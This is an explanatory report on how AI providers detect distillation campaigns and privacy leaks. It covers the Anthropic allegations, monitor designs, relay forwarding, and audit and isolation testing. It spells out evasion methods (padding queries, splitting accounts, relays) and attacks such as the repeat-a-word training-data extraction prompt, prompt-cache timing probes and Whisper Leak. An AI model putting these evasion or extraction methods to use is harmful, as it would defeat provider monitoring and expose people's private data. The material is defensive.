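The figure of 470 exchanges per account per day is rough, because Anthropic counts 3,500 accounts at the campaign's peak but also mentions a pool of nearly 5,000. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier, in a June letter to US senators, attributed nearly 29 million exchanges and 25,000 fake accounts to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. If all 25,000 had shared the 151 million exchanges equally, each would have averaged about 66 a day, still 11 or 12 times as many as the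 relay's accounts.

A limit on unusual volume might catch an account that sends 470 requests a day, although a legitimate coding agent can make 200 in a single task. Alibaba's software also added the same fixed prompt to every request, which Anthropic could search for. Moonshot's accounts sent only six requests a day, and real customers had written them, so Anthropic had neither unusual volume nor a fixed prompt to look for.

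### From one account to a window of traffic

Early detectors examined one account at a time. PRADA, from 2019, measures how far each new query is from the account's earlier ones. It assumes these distances follow a bell curve for ordinary users and raises an alarm when they don't. SEAT, from 2021, counts queries that closely resemble one another. Both need enough queries from one account to find a pattern, so an attacker can evade them by splitting the queries among more accounts.

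Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested windows of 1,500 queries instead, which could come from one customer or many. An encoder first turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings have similar numbers. The detector then computes a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is:

MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within ordinary traffic − 2 × average similarity between the two

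If the window contains only ordinary traffic, the three averages are about equal. If each is 0.4, the result is 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.4 = 0. A window full of algebra might have an average similarity of 0.6 within itself and only 0.3 to ordinary traffic, which gives 0.6 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. The detector raises an alarm when the result is higher than 95% of the results from comparing ordinary traffic with itself.

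The table shows average results for 14 pairings of a copier's queries with ordinary ones.

| Detector | False alarms | Caught when 5% of the window is the copier's | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Liu and colleagues had to adapt PRADA and SEAT to windows of traffic, so the comparison is a little unfair to those two methods. It also favours MMD because the ordinary windows came from the same collections as the reference traffic, whereas a provider has to compare this week's traffic with last month's. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) ran the MMD test on real weeks of chat traffic, with a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms. The actual false alarm rate was 11.6%,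 and the test caught 60% of the campaigns that used a dataset of maths questions.

### Looking for accounts that move together

Khilar assumes that the provider has found no shared payment card or network address, and has only the queries and the account that sent each one. Every week, the monitor goes through five steps:

1. It summarises the topics of each account's queries in a fingerprint.
2. It compares the fingerprint with ordinary traffic from the previous four weeks, which leaves the account's deviation from normal.
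3. It selects a group of accounts that deviate in the same direction.
4. It scores the group by how concentrated its queries are.
5. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than 99% of the scores from past weeks.

Ordinary users' accounts can also look coordinated. Before a homework deadline, hundreds of students may ask about the same problem, and a company's programs may send near-identical prompts from several accounts. The monitor can therefore find a campaign only if its accounts stand out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week. Khilar calls this limit the benign-coordination barrier.

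#### The mathematics

For the fingerprint, an encoder φ gives each query *x* a position in a space of topics. The monitor then chooses many random directions and scales, called frequencies. For each frequency ω, it adds up one term for each of the account's queries:

ρ(ω) = Σ e^(−*i*ω·φ(*x*))

Each term works like an arrow of length one whose direction depends on the query's position. Arrows for similar queries point in nearly the same direction and add up, while arrows for unrelated queries mostly cancel. The sum of 30 arrows has a length close to 30 if the queries are very similar, but typically about √30, or 5.5, if they are unrelated.

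The deviation from normal is:

*y* = *V*^(−1/2) (ρ − *n*μ) / √*n*

Here *n* is the account's number of queries, μ is the average fingerprint of one ordinary query, and *V* is the variation among ordinary queries. Dividing by that variation keeps popular topics from looking suspicious.

The monitor next subtracts the week's average deviation from every account and calculates how closely each pair of accounts points in the same direction:

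*r* = (*y*₁ · *y*₂) / (|*y*₁| |*y*₂|)

Dividing by the two lengths matters because a copier can mix ordinary questions into each account's traffic, which makes the deviation smaller but leaves its direction roughly the same. A toy example with two topics, maths and chemistry, shows the effect:

| Account | Deviation (maths, chemistry) | Length | *r* with the first copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier, maths only | (6, 2) | 6.3 | – |
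| Copier, half ordinary questions | (3, 1) | 3.2 | 1.00 |
| Chemistry student | (0, 10) | 10.0 | 0.32 |

Comparing the directions of deviations pairs the two copiers, while looking for large deviations would pick out the student. To keep a single unusual user from dominating the result, Khilar also sets each account's correlation with itself to zero and calls this "hollowing".

To find a group, the monitor puts the correlations between accounts in a table and computes its top eigenvector, which gives each account a weight. The weights are largest for accounts that correlate strongly with one another, and the eigenvalue measures how strong the pattern is. If 50 accounts all correlate at 0.5 with each other and with nobody else, the eigenvalue is 49 × 0.5 = 24.5, compared with 0.5 for a lone pair with the same correlation. The monitor then selects the smallest set of accounts that together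 carry half the weight.

It scores that group as log *S*(coarse) − log *S*(fine), where *S*(coarse) measures how concentrated the queries are by broad topic and *S*(fine) measures how concentrated they are by near-identical wording. A group scores high if its queries stay on one subject without repeating each other. Khilar chose this score because he believed distillation datasets contain few duplicates, but adding exact repeats only cut detection from 79% to 73%. Weekly changes in traffic affect both terms and largely cancel out, which is the score's practical advantage.

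Khilar set the alarm threshold from whole weeks of past traffic instead of shuffling accounts between weeks. Shuffling is a common shortcut, but it separates students who have the same homework, which makes ordinary traffic look less coordinated than it is. Setting the threshold once also failed, because thresholds from early weeks were meant to allow 1% false alarms but raised them in 12% of later weeks.

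### Seventeen untouched weeks

Khilar developed the monitor on about a million user messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and treated each anonymised network address as an account. Repeatedly adjusting a design on the same data makes it look better than it is, so Khilar froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks of data, from May to September 2024.

Each simulated campaign replaced 50 ordinary accounts with 50 colluding ones controlled by a single copier. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each, so none was unusually busy. The table compares three versions of the monitor: one that gives more weight to accounts with large deviations, one that uses only direction, and one that uses direction but examines up to 20 groups.

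| | Size | Direction | Direction, many groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| *Campaigns caught* | | | |
| Dataset of maths questions | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, half ordinary questions | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real users' questions, with extra maths | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Random real users' questions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Spreading a simple campaign over 50 accounts doesn't hide it, though monitors that judged each account alone caught at most 1% of such campaigns in the earlier weeks. Only the direction-based version still caught campaigns padded with ordinary questions. It caught more of them, 96%, when it monitored nearly all of a week's accounts instead of smaller samples.

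The false-alarm rate of about 2% is twice what Khilar intended, and the estimate is imprecise because all the alarms came from two or three of the 17 weeks. A campaign that grows slowly can also become part of the "ordinary" traffic that sets the threshold. This cut the direction-based version's detection rate from 98% to 32%, and the other two versions' rates to almost zero. Khilar recommends keeping a fixed set of older reference weeks alongside the recent ones.

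The bigger obstacle to using the monitor is that colluding accounts are a small share of all accounts on a large API. They made up 14 to 50% of the accounts in these tests. When their share was 2.5% or lower, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns while keeping false alarms low. If a provider had a million active accounts, Alibaba's 3,500 accounts would be 0.35% of them.

In a larger population, with 50 colluding accounts among 10,000, the colluding group would still have scored above the threshold, but the size-based version selected other accounts to score. The version that examines many groups could find the colluding accounts, but Khilar couldn't get its false alarms below 5% at this scale.

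Chat traffic may also be a poor guide to API traffic. Companies run automated programs through APIs, often using one template across many keys, so ordinary API traffic is probably more coordinated than chat traffic. Coordination varied a lot even within WildChat. Khilar compared the top eigenvalue of real weeks with that of shuffled ones, and the ratio rose from 1.14 in the development weeks to 2.22 in the later ones. Providers would have to measure coordination in their own logs before they could predict how well such a monitor would work.

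### What hiding costs the copier

Avoiding detection is of little use to a copier if the collected answers teach its model little. Khilar therefore trained a small, 360-million-parameter model on the questions and answers that each campaign would have collected, then tested it on 400 school maths problems. Before training, the model had solved 3.5% of them.

With 3,000 queries, the maths dataset raised the score of the copier's model by 10.4 percentage points. Replacing half the dataset with ordinary questions reduced the gain to 7.6 points, about the same as sending half as many maths questions without padding. The campaigns that evaded every detector gained less. One approach selected real users' questions with extra maths and gained 2.2 points. The most successful approach had another model rewrite maths problems in the style of real users, then kept a mix that closely matched real questions.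 It gained 4.4 points, or 42% of the full gain.

The difference between 10.4 and 4.4 points is 24 problems out of 400, measured on one student model in two training runs. The answers came from datasets and old logs, not from a live frontier model. By contrast, a model that already had some mathematical ability gained 9.8 points from 100 questions and no more from 900, and padding did not reduce its gain. Khilar suggests that it was only learning the format of the answers. A copier who wants to improve an existing skill may therefore be able to hide behind padding without losing any of the benefit, while one who needs to teach a new skill has to send many useful questions.

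### How much a patient copier can hide

The campaign that is hardest to detect uses real users' questions and slightly increases the share that is useful to the copier. In WildChat, 1.48% of ordinary queries are useful maths questions. A copier sending 1,640 queries a week for 12 weeks sends 19,680, so about 291 would be useful even if they were a random sample of ordinary traffic. The number that the copier can add without standing out is roughly:

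extra useful queries ≈ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) *n* ln(1/α))

where *p* is the ordinary share of useful queries, *n* is the total number of queries and α is the false-alarm rate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, ln(1/α) is 4.605, so the result is:

√(2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × 4.605) ≈ 51

The number of useful questions in a random sample of this size has a standard deviation of about 17, so an excess of 51 is three standard deviations, about where chance stops being a plausible explanation. This limit grows with the square root of traffic, so sending four times as many queries only doubles the excess to about 103.

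This limit applies to an ideal monitor that already knows which accounts to watch and what share of ordinary queries is useful. Real monitors know neither for certain, so copiers can hide more. The limit also protects skills less when many customers use them. If 30% of ordinary queries were useful to the copier, as might happen with coding, the same 19,680 queries would contain about 5,900 useful ones before the copier added any, and the limit on extra useful queries would rise to 195. Most of the campaigns that Anthropic describes targeted coding and agent tasks.

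### Why a benchmark looks like copying

Suppose a hospital wants to know which model is best at calculating drug doses. Ten programmers each run part of a standard test through the API, using their own accounts. The provider receives hundreds of questions on one narrow subject from ten accounts that started on the same day. Someone collecting answers to train a copy of the model could produce identical traffic, because the two cases differ only in how the answers are used.

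Khilar simulated this with ordinary groups working through a public set of school maths problems. In the untouched weeks, the direction-based monitor flagged every group of ten accounts and 34% of groups of three. The size-based version flagged 87 to 88% of the groups, about as often as it flagged real campaigns. In the development weeks, a test covering many subjects triggered it only 2 to 7% of the time. The monitor detects groups of accounts that concentrate on an unusual topic, whatever their reason.

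Adjusting the threshold can't separate evaluations from distillation, since both kinds of traffic get the same score. A provider could let customers announce evaluations in advance, but a distiller could make the same announcement. A reviewer has to check who the customer is and whether the questions stop when the test is finished. A benchmark of 1,000 questions needs only a few runs, while a distiller usually wants to ask new questions every day.

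### Why relays may be invisible

Relays are harder to detect than campaigns that write their own questions, because they have an endless supply of real ones. The argument that no monitor can find them from queries alone has four premises:

1. The monitor uses only the queries and which account sent each one.
2. A relay forwards real people's requests, so the queries from its accounts follow the same pattern as those of some group of ordinary users.
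3. Groups of ordinary users like that one are common.
4. The provider can tolerate only a few false alarms.

Suppose such an ordinary group appears in half of all weeks. A monitor that detected the relay with probability *d* would also flag the ordinary group with probability *d*, so at least *d*/2 of ordinary weeks would have a false alarm. If the provider allows false alarms in 1% of weeks, *d* can't exceed 2%. If similar groups appeared in only 2% of weeks, *d* could be as high as 50%. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise, which can be tested only with a provider's own logs.

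The second premise is the most likely to fail. The relay account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers probably switched subjects more often than one person's account would. DeepSeek forwarded requests only from selected users of certain coding tools, which may have made its traffic unusually uniform. Anyone copying a model who also wants its hidden reasoning has to send requests that ordinary users wouldn't. Khilar didn't simulate a relay, so nobody yet knows how much these differences help detection.

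Detection is harder still when the copier buys saved conversations, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. The people who had those conversations weren't copying anything, and the buyer can get the conversations without querying the model.

### Linking accounts by other evidence

The first premise, that the provider has only queries to work with, is usually false. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns mainly through network addresses, request metadata and other traces of the machines involved. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

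A provider can link accounts that share details. If account A uses the same payment card as B, and B uses the same server as C, all three may belong to one operator. Some shared details are stronger evidence than others. Two accounts that use one payment card are probably connected, but 5,000 students who don't know each other may share a university's network address. If the provider treated every shared address as a link, it could mistake the whole university for a single extraction campaign.

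The US agencies' advisory recommends that companies compare usage with subscription type and look for new accounts that immediately reach their limits and for traffic on the scale of a large business. The other four signals in the table come from SecureWorld's summary. The innocent explanations are examples of what an investigator would need to rule out.

| Signal | What it may indicate | Innocent explanation |
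|---|---|---|
| Very heavy use for the type of subscription | A team or relay sharing one subscription | One developer running agents overnight |
| Maximum use from the first day | A replacement for a banned account | A company moving its product from another provider |
| Traffic on the scale of a large business | A relay or a pool of accounts | A small product that has become popular |
| Similar registration and payment details | One operator opening many accounts | Colleagues using a company card |
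| Coordinated timing across accounts | Software dividing up the work | Scheduled jobs that start on the hour |
| Frequent switching between models | Software choosing whichever route is available | A customer comparing models |
| Up to millions of queries on one topic | Collection of training data | A hospital processing old records |

No single signal is strong evidence, but an account that shows five deserves attention. Copiers try to remove these signals. Alibaba's first pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes central systems that route requests across APIs, cloud providers and aggregators according to availability and quotas.

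Linking some of a campaign's accounts can make query monitoring much more useful. In tests with 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, Khilar started from 30% of a campaign's accounts and added those whose queries correlated most strongly with them. This recovered 96 to 100% of the campaign. For example, a provider that had linked 15 of 50 colluding accounts by payment card could find nearly all the rest. The test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, and it used thresholds chosen with knowledge of the answer, so real results would be worse. Still, this looks more practical than searching all accounts with no starting point.

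Khilar also simulated a more active test, in which the provider slows down a suspected group in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether its work moves to other accounts. The random timing keeps a copier from preparing by gradually changing what looks normal. Over 12 weeks, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to other accounts, as long as the provider hadn't already flagged all of those accounts. But an honest team with backup accounts also triggered it 82 to 98% of the time, and the provider would be slowing down legitimate customers on and off for those 12 weeks.

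Linking accounts doesn't necessarily identify the company behind them. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies use the same relays. A provider can often be confident that a thousand accounts belong to one relay and still be unsure which company received a particular answer.

### Sharing between providers

Someone copying a model can also divide the work among several AI companies. Anthropic says that Zhipu had another US developer's model solve hacking challenges and used Claude mainly to grade the solutions. Neither US developer's logs would contain the whole operation. The US agencies therefore want model providers, cloud companies and aggregators to compare what they observe, and Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities.

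In an April 2026 White House memo, the administration planned to share information about distillation attempts with US AI companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International. Lawfare's commentators found the specific commitments underwhelming. SecureWorld points out that the agencies' September advisory doesn't specify who would organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would need.

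The privacy objection depends on what the companies share. A fixed prompt that appears in millions of fraudulent requests reveals little about any honest person. Card details and network addresses identify real people, including people whose cards a relay has stolen. Sharing whole prompts would be worst, since relayed requests can contain strangers' personal data. A hospital that chose one provider for its privacy terms also wouldn't expect a rival provider to receive its prompts. Companies could share hashed card numbers and look for matches, but a recipient might be able to recover the numbers by guessing, as with hashed email addresses.

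The companies are also competitors, and a list of suspicious accounts could reveal who a rival's customers are and how much they buy. If every provider blocked the accounts on a shared list, a start-up that one of them had wrongly flagged could lose access to all the leading models. That start-up might be lawfully developing a competing model, and US antitrust law can prohibit competitors from agreeing to refuse to serve a customer.

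A neutral organisation could reduce both problems by collecting the indicators and telling each provider only about matches with its own accounts. Each provider would then investigate and decide for itself. This would be slower than a common blocklist, but the other providers wouldn't automatically repeat one company's mistake.

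## Detecting privacy incidents

Copying a model requires repeated requests, which the provider can count, but private data can leak without an unusual request, often through a system the provider doesn't run. Where to look depends on whether the data leaks through the model, machines that customers share, the connection, a log, a supplier, or a relay the user doesn't know about.

### Text the model has memorised

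A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text, and it can memorize some passages word for word, especially if they appear many times. A later prompt may cause the model to output one of these passages. The passage may come from a web page or, if a customer has fine-tuned the model, from the customer's files.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After many repetitions, the model began producing other text, some of it copied exactly from its training data. Queries costing about $200 produced more than 10,000 distinct copied passages. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

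The prompt was unusual enough that a provider could search for it, but other prompts might have the same effect. A long exact match between an answer and the training data is a more general signal. Only the developer can check for such matches, because a deployer has no copy of the training data apart from any examples it supplied for fine-tuning.

### Machines that customers share

A provider's servers handle many customers at once, and a programming error can send one customer's data to another. OpenAI described such an error in *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023). In simplified form, it worked like this:

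1. Anna opens her account page, and a server requests her details from a shared data store.
2. Anna closes the page. The server cancels the request, but the store still sends its reply.
3. The server keeps the connection open for reuse, with Anna's reply waiting in it.
4. Ben opens his account page. The server uses the same connection, reads the first reply it finds and shows Ben Anna's details.

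The leftover reply was usually the wrong type of data and caused an error, but sometimes it matched the expected type, and some users saw the titles of strangers' chats. During a nine-hour window, the bug may also have revealed the names, email addresses and last four card digits of 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers. A system can detect this kind of incident by checking that data belongs to the user who requested it, and OpenAI added such a check. The incident affected a chat website, but model APIs also reuse connections.

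#### Cached prompts

Response times on shared machines can also leak information. Many providers cache prompts, which means they store the model's calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, so the answer starts sooner. If all customers share one cache, a fast answer can reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024. They used two accounts, normally in different organisations:

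1. The "victim" account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters.
2. The "attacker" account sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and measures how long the first token takes to arrive.
3. The researchers also time completely new random prompts, which can't be in the cache.
4. They collect 250 timings of each kind and test whether the matching prompts got faster answers.

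Gu and colleagues counted a difference in response times only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests. They found that eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. OpenAI did so for an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, but kept the cache for GPT-4o mini within each organisation. Anthropic also kept its Claude 3 Haiku cache within each organisation. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported the results to them privately.

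Reading a stranger's prompt this way would be much harder than detecting the cache. The attacker has to guess the opening, and each guess enters the cache, so the attacker can't confirm a result by repeating the measurement. A hospital that starts every prompt with the same template reveals most of the opening, but correctly guessing one name at the end would probably change the timing very little. In the provider's logs, an attempt might appear as a burst of requests with nearly identical openings, each for one output token.

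### The size and timing of encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the words of an answer from anyone watching the connection, but it doesn't hide how much data passes or when. If a provider streams an answer one token at a time, longer tokens make larger packets. The last packet of "The lump is malignant" could then be visibly larger than the last packet of "The lump is benign".

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) recorded encrypted traffic from 28 models and trained classifiers to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from unrelated ones. They then estimated how well the classifiers would work if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For many models, the classifier could find 5 to 20% of the money laundering conversations without a false alarm. An internet provider or a government could use the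 method to identify people who ask about a banned subject.

McDonald and Bar Or tried adding random padding, sending several tokens together and inserting dummy packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to streamed answers, and Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk on its own service.

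An eavesdropper only copies packets, so neither the customer nor the provider can detect the attack. They can only test whether it would work, by recording their own traffic and training a classifier on it. A deployer that handles very sensitive questions can also turn off streaming, which hides the individual tokens but not the answer's total length.

### Logs, suppliers and stolen sessions

A provider's stored records can leak from the provider or from any company that holds a copy. In November 2025, an intruder exported data from Mixpanel, whose software OpenAI used to analyse visits to its API website. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI told its customers the next day and stopped using Mixpanel.

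The data exported from Mixpanel included API customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no prompts, passwords, payment details or API keys. A thief could still use it, because an email with the right name and organisation number is more likely to trick someone into handing over a key. The warning sign was an unusually large export, which would have appeared in Mixpanel's logs, so OpenAI could have missed it even if its own systems were working perfectly.

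Private conversations can also leak from the customer's side. The OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes malware that took over logged-in Claude sessions. The thieves used up paid credit and could see private data. Anthropic revoked their access and refunded the victims. A provider may notice this theft when one session is active in two places, but malware that sends requests through the victim's computer would avoid that signal.

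In July 2026, *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data* (Cox, 2026) reported that strangers could find many people's Claude chats and creations through Google. Some of those people may not have realised the material was public. A stranger opening one of these pages looks to the provider like normal use of the sharing feature, so an organisation may learn more by searching the web for its own project names.

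### The conversations forwarded to Claude

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of sending their users' conversations to Claude without the users' knowledge, so that they could train their own models on Claude's responses.

| Company | What Anthropic says it did | What the conversations contained |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Forwarded live requests, displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's and saved some of the exchanges | Surveillance records of one person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu; internal code and working credentials from several large Chinese companies |
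| DeepSeek | Forwarded live requests from selected users of coding tools | A Chinese technology company's plans for its main AI programme; working credentials for a Russian government database; work on a case system for a Chinese police force |
| Xiaomi | Saved users' conversations with its MiMo models and replayed them to Claude later | Names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages |

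Most of the requests that Moonshot relayed over ten days went to Claude's Opus models. In one, a user asked whether a person on camera was behaving abnormally. Anthropic thinks this user was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. An engineer at a large state-owned company supplied code and credentials while building an internal system.

DeepSeek's software searched incoming requests for text that identified tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and tagged the people using them. It then forwarded requests from some of the tagged users, including an IT operator handling data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry.

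Xiaomi's users got their answers from MiMo. Many reached it through routing services, which offer models from several companies and are popular in the United States and Europe. A developer in Berlin might therefore have chosen a Xiaomi model through a routing service without expecting the conversation to be sent on through a relay to Anthropic. Anthropic found no indication that Americans' data was exposed. It suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro partly to collect conversations, since most of the copying began as the trial was ending.

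Anthropic is less certain about what users had been told than its summary suggests. The summary says the companies rerouted requests without users' knowledge or permission. The detailed account says Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot notified its customers, and that DeepSeek's customers were "likely" unaware. It also calls the practices "likely inconsistent" with privacy laws and the companies' own terms.

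According to 林's *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (2026), Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek didn't answer an inquiry sent outside office hours. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) also presented the forwarding as Anthropic's allegation and gave no independent evidence.

China's internet regulator seems to have taken the allegation seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the regulator was investigating both companies. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reported that the regulator had summoned all seven developers Anthropic named and questioned staff at these two, but had not decided on any penalty by 22 September. The investigation doesn't prove the allegation. But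 the regulator is not focusing on Alibaba's much larger campaign, which suggests that it is at least as worried about Chinese data reaching an American company as about the copying.

#### What a user could notice

A user can test whether a service runs the model it advertises. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes research by CISPA, a German computer security institute, on services that resell access to models. A model sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a set of medical exam questions, while the real one scored 83.82% through Google's API. If a model's weights are public, a customer can also run it independently and compare its answers with the service's.

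Testing the answers works best when the service replaces every answer. Since DeepSeek forwarded only some coding users' requests, exam questions sent through an ordinary program would probably have gone to the real DeepSeek model. Xiaomi replayed conversations after they had ended, so no test of the answers could have revealed the replays. The company that receives relayed requests is better placed to detect them. Anthropic, for example, could look for incoming conversations in which the user addresses the model as Kimi.

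### Why request logs miss so much

A request log records what callers asked the API to do. In many leaks the person who gets the data never calls the API, or calls it in a way that looks normal.

| Leak | What the request log contains |
|---|---|
| Memorised text | The answer, if the provider keeps text, but nothing to mark a phone number as private |
| Mixed-up replies | Two normal requests, possibly with the answers the server *meant* to send |
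| Shared cache | Ordinary short requests from the attacker |
| Eavesdropping | Nothing from the eavesdropper |
| Supplier breach | Nothing, because the theft happens on another company's system |
| Hidden relay | A normal request and a normal answer |
| Stolen session or key | The thief's requests, under the victim's name |

Keeping more text in the request log helps detect only a few of these incidents, and the extra text can itself leak. Detecting the others requires evidence from outside the log.

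### Planted records

An organization can detect a leak by planting a marker, a false record that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. For example, a hospital could invent a patient and give her an email address that appears nowhere else. Any message to that address would mean somebody had obtained her record. If the hospital uses a different address for her in its file store, its log archive and the data it sends to a supplier, the address also shows which copy leaked.

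The same method works for accounts. A charity can register with its provider under an email address it uses for nothing else. If anyone other than the provider writes to that address, there has probably been a leak. A planted password or API key can reveal a leak sooner, because thieves tend to test credentials quickly.

A planted email address or password reveals a theft only if somebody uses it, but the hospital can raise an alarm whenever anybody opens a marker among the files it stores itself. If it hides letters about ten fake patients among 10,000 letters and a thief downloads 500 at random, the chance that the thief takes at least one marker is about 40%. With 50 markers the chance is about 92%, but the hospital then has to keep 50 fake patients out of its appointment lists and statistics.

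Markers can also test whether a model has memorised its training data. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible markers) − log₂(rank)

Suppose the hospital adds "Marguerite Oxquill's reference is 482913" to its fine-tuning examples. The hospital then ranks all one million possible six-digit numbers by the probability the finished model assigns to each. If the model has learned nothing about the marker, the true number will typically rank around 500,000th, an exposure of 1. If it ranks first, the exposure is 19.9, and the odds of that happening by chance are one in a million. Other records that appeared equally often in the training data may then also be at risk.

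Calculating the rank requires token probabilities, which some providers withhold. Without them, the hospital can have the model complete the sentence many times and check whether 482913 appears. This test is less sensitive because the model may have partly learned the number without ever producing it.

### Testing isolation

An isolation test checks that one customer can't read another's data. The tester opens accounts A and B, uploads a marker file using A and tries to retrieve it using B. The tester should try every route, including opening the file by its identifier, searching for its text, listing stored files and collecting A's batch results. The error should be the same as for a file that doesn't exist, because "you may not read this file" confirms to an attacker that the file exists. The timing experiment by Gu and colleagues is an isolation test for caches.

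A provider can run these tests after every software update. A hospital can also run them on its own application, using two invented doctors on different wards.

Tests like these are much better at finding missing permission checks, which fail every time, than at finding rare accidents. If a server mixed up one reply in a million, a test of 10,000 requests would have about a 1% chance of detecting it. OpenAI's 2023 error also depended on somebody cancelling a request at the wrong moment, so a test on a quiet system would probably have missed it. Testers can improve their chances by creating heavy traffic and cancelling requests at random, but checking the owner of every live reply is safer.

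### Unusual reads and personal data in answers

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends regularly monitoring interactions with the model's interface as a defence against requests for other people's objects. A simple alert counts file reads. If the letter application normally opens 30 files an hour, 500 in one hour warrants a phone call. A thief could avoid this alert by taking 20 files a day for 25 days, so it also helps to count how many different patients' files each caller opens. The alerts should cover staff who read logs, since a log archive may contain more private text than any one application.

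It is hard to detect privacy incidents by scanning a model's answers for personal data. Software can find card numbers fairly well, because their last digit is a checksum that nine out of ten random numbers fail. But every hospital letter contains a name, an address and a diagnosis, so a scanner that flags personal data would flag every letter.

A more useful scanner checks whether the data belongs in the answer. If Dr Adeyemi's prompt and the attached records concern only Mr Osei, but the model's letter mentions Mrs Lindqvist, someone should find out why. She might be his daughter, or the model might have invented her, but she could also be another patient whose record reached the model by mistake. The scanner should save the type and location of the match but not the name, so that its alerts don't become another store of private data.

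### Hard cases for the definition

An exposure counts as a privacy incident if the person who gets the data is not "entitled" to it. Entitlement often depends on the purpose of the access and on agreements that cannot be seen in the traffic.

Suppose a manager pastes a colleague's medical record into a chatbot and asks for a summary. If she handles sick leave, needs the record for that and uses a tool her employer has approved for health data, there is no incident. If she uses her personal account, the provider receives a record it has no agreement to process, which is an incident even if nobody at the company reads it. If she took the record from an unlocked drawer, the incident began before she opened the chatbot. The provider receives the same text in all three cases, so the employer is much better able to tell them apart.

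A safety reviewer who uses their access to read a former partner's chats causes a privacy incident. Using the same access to read a flagged conversation under rules the customer has accepted isn't an incident, even if the user dislikes it. Both appear in the audit log as authorised reads, so the log needs a case number for each read, and somebody has to check that the case is real.

This rule is hard to apply to the forwarded conversations. Anthropic's terms allow it to investigate accounts that break its policies, but the people who opened the accounts had agreed to those terms, while the engineer who thought he was using Kimi had not. If Anthropic's description of events is right, the forwarding was a privacy incident. Anthropic's later review of the same text seems defensible as a way to find out what had happened, although it gave more strangers access to the engineer's code.

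A model that repeats a restaurant's phone number exposes nothing, because the restaurant wants people to have it. Repeating a private person's number from a stolen database does expose it, even if copies of that database are all over the web. Other cases fall in between. Suppose a woman put her number on a club's web page in 2014 and has since had it removed. European data-protection law still treats the number as personal data, and she may be able to ask the developer to stop the model from repeating it. It is less clear whether each answer that contains the number is an incident. It would be reasonable to treat an answer as one if it gives the number to somebody who has only her name, since that person could no longer have found it on the club's page.

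## Acting on an alert: throttling, bans, appeals and reports

When a detector raises an *alert*, a signal that something may be wrong, someone has to decide what to do about the customer. A *finding* is a conclusion, based on evidence, that a particular account broke a rule. A *sanction* is a restriction the provider then imposes.

Suppose a detector flags the hospital's research team for sending 40,000 similar prompts overnight. To conclude that the team is distilling the model, the provider needs evidence that would be unlikely if the team were honest, such as repeated requests for the model's hidden reasoning or a payment card shared with banned accounts.

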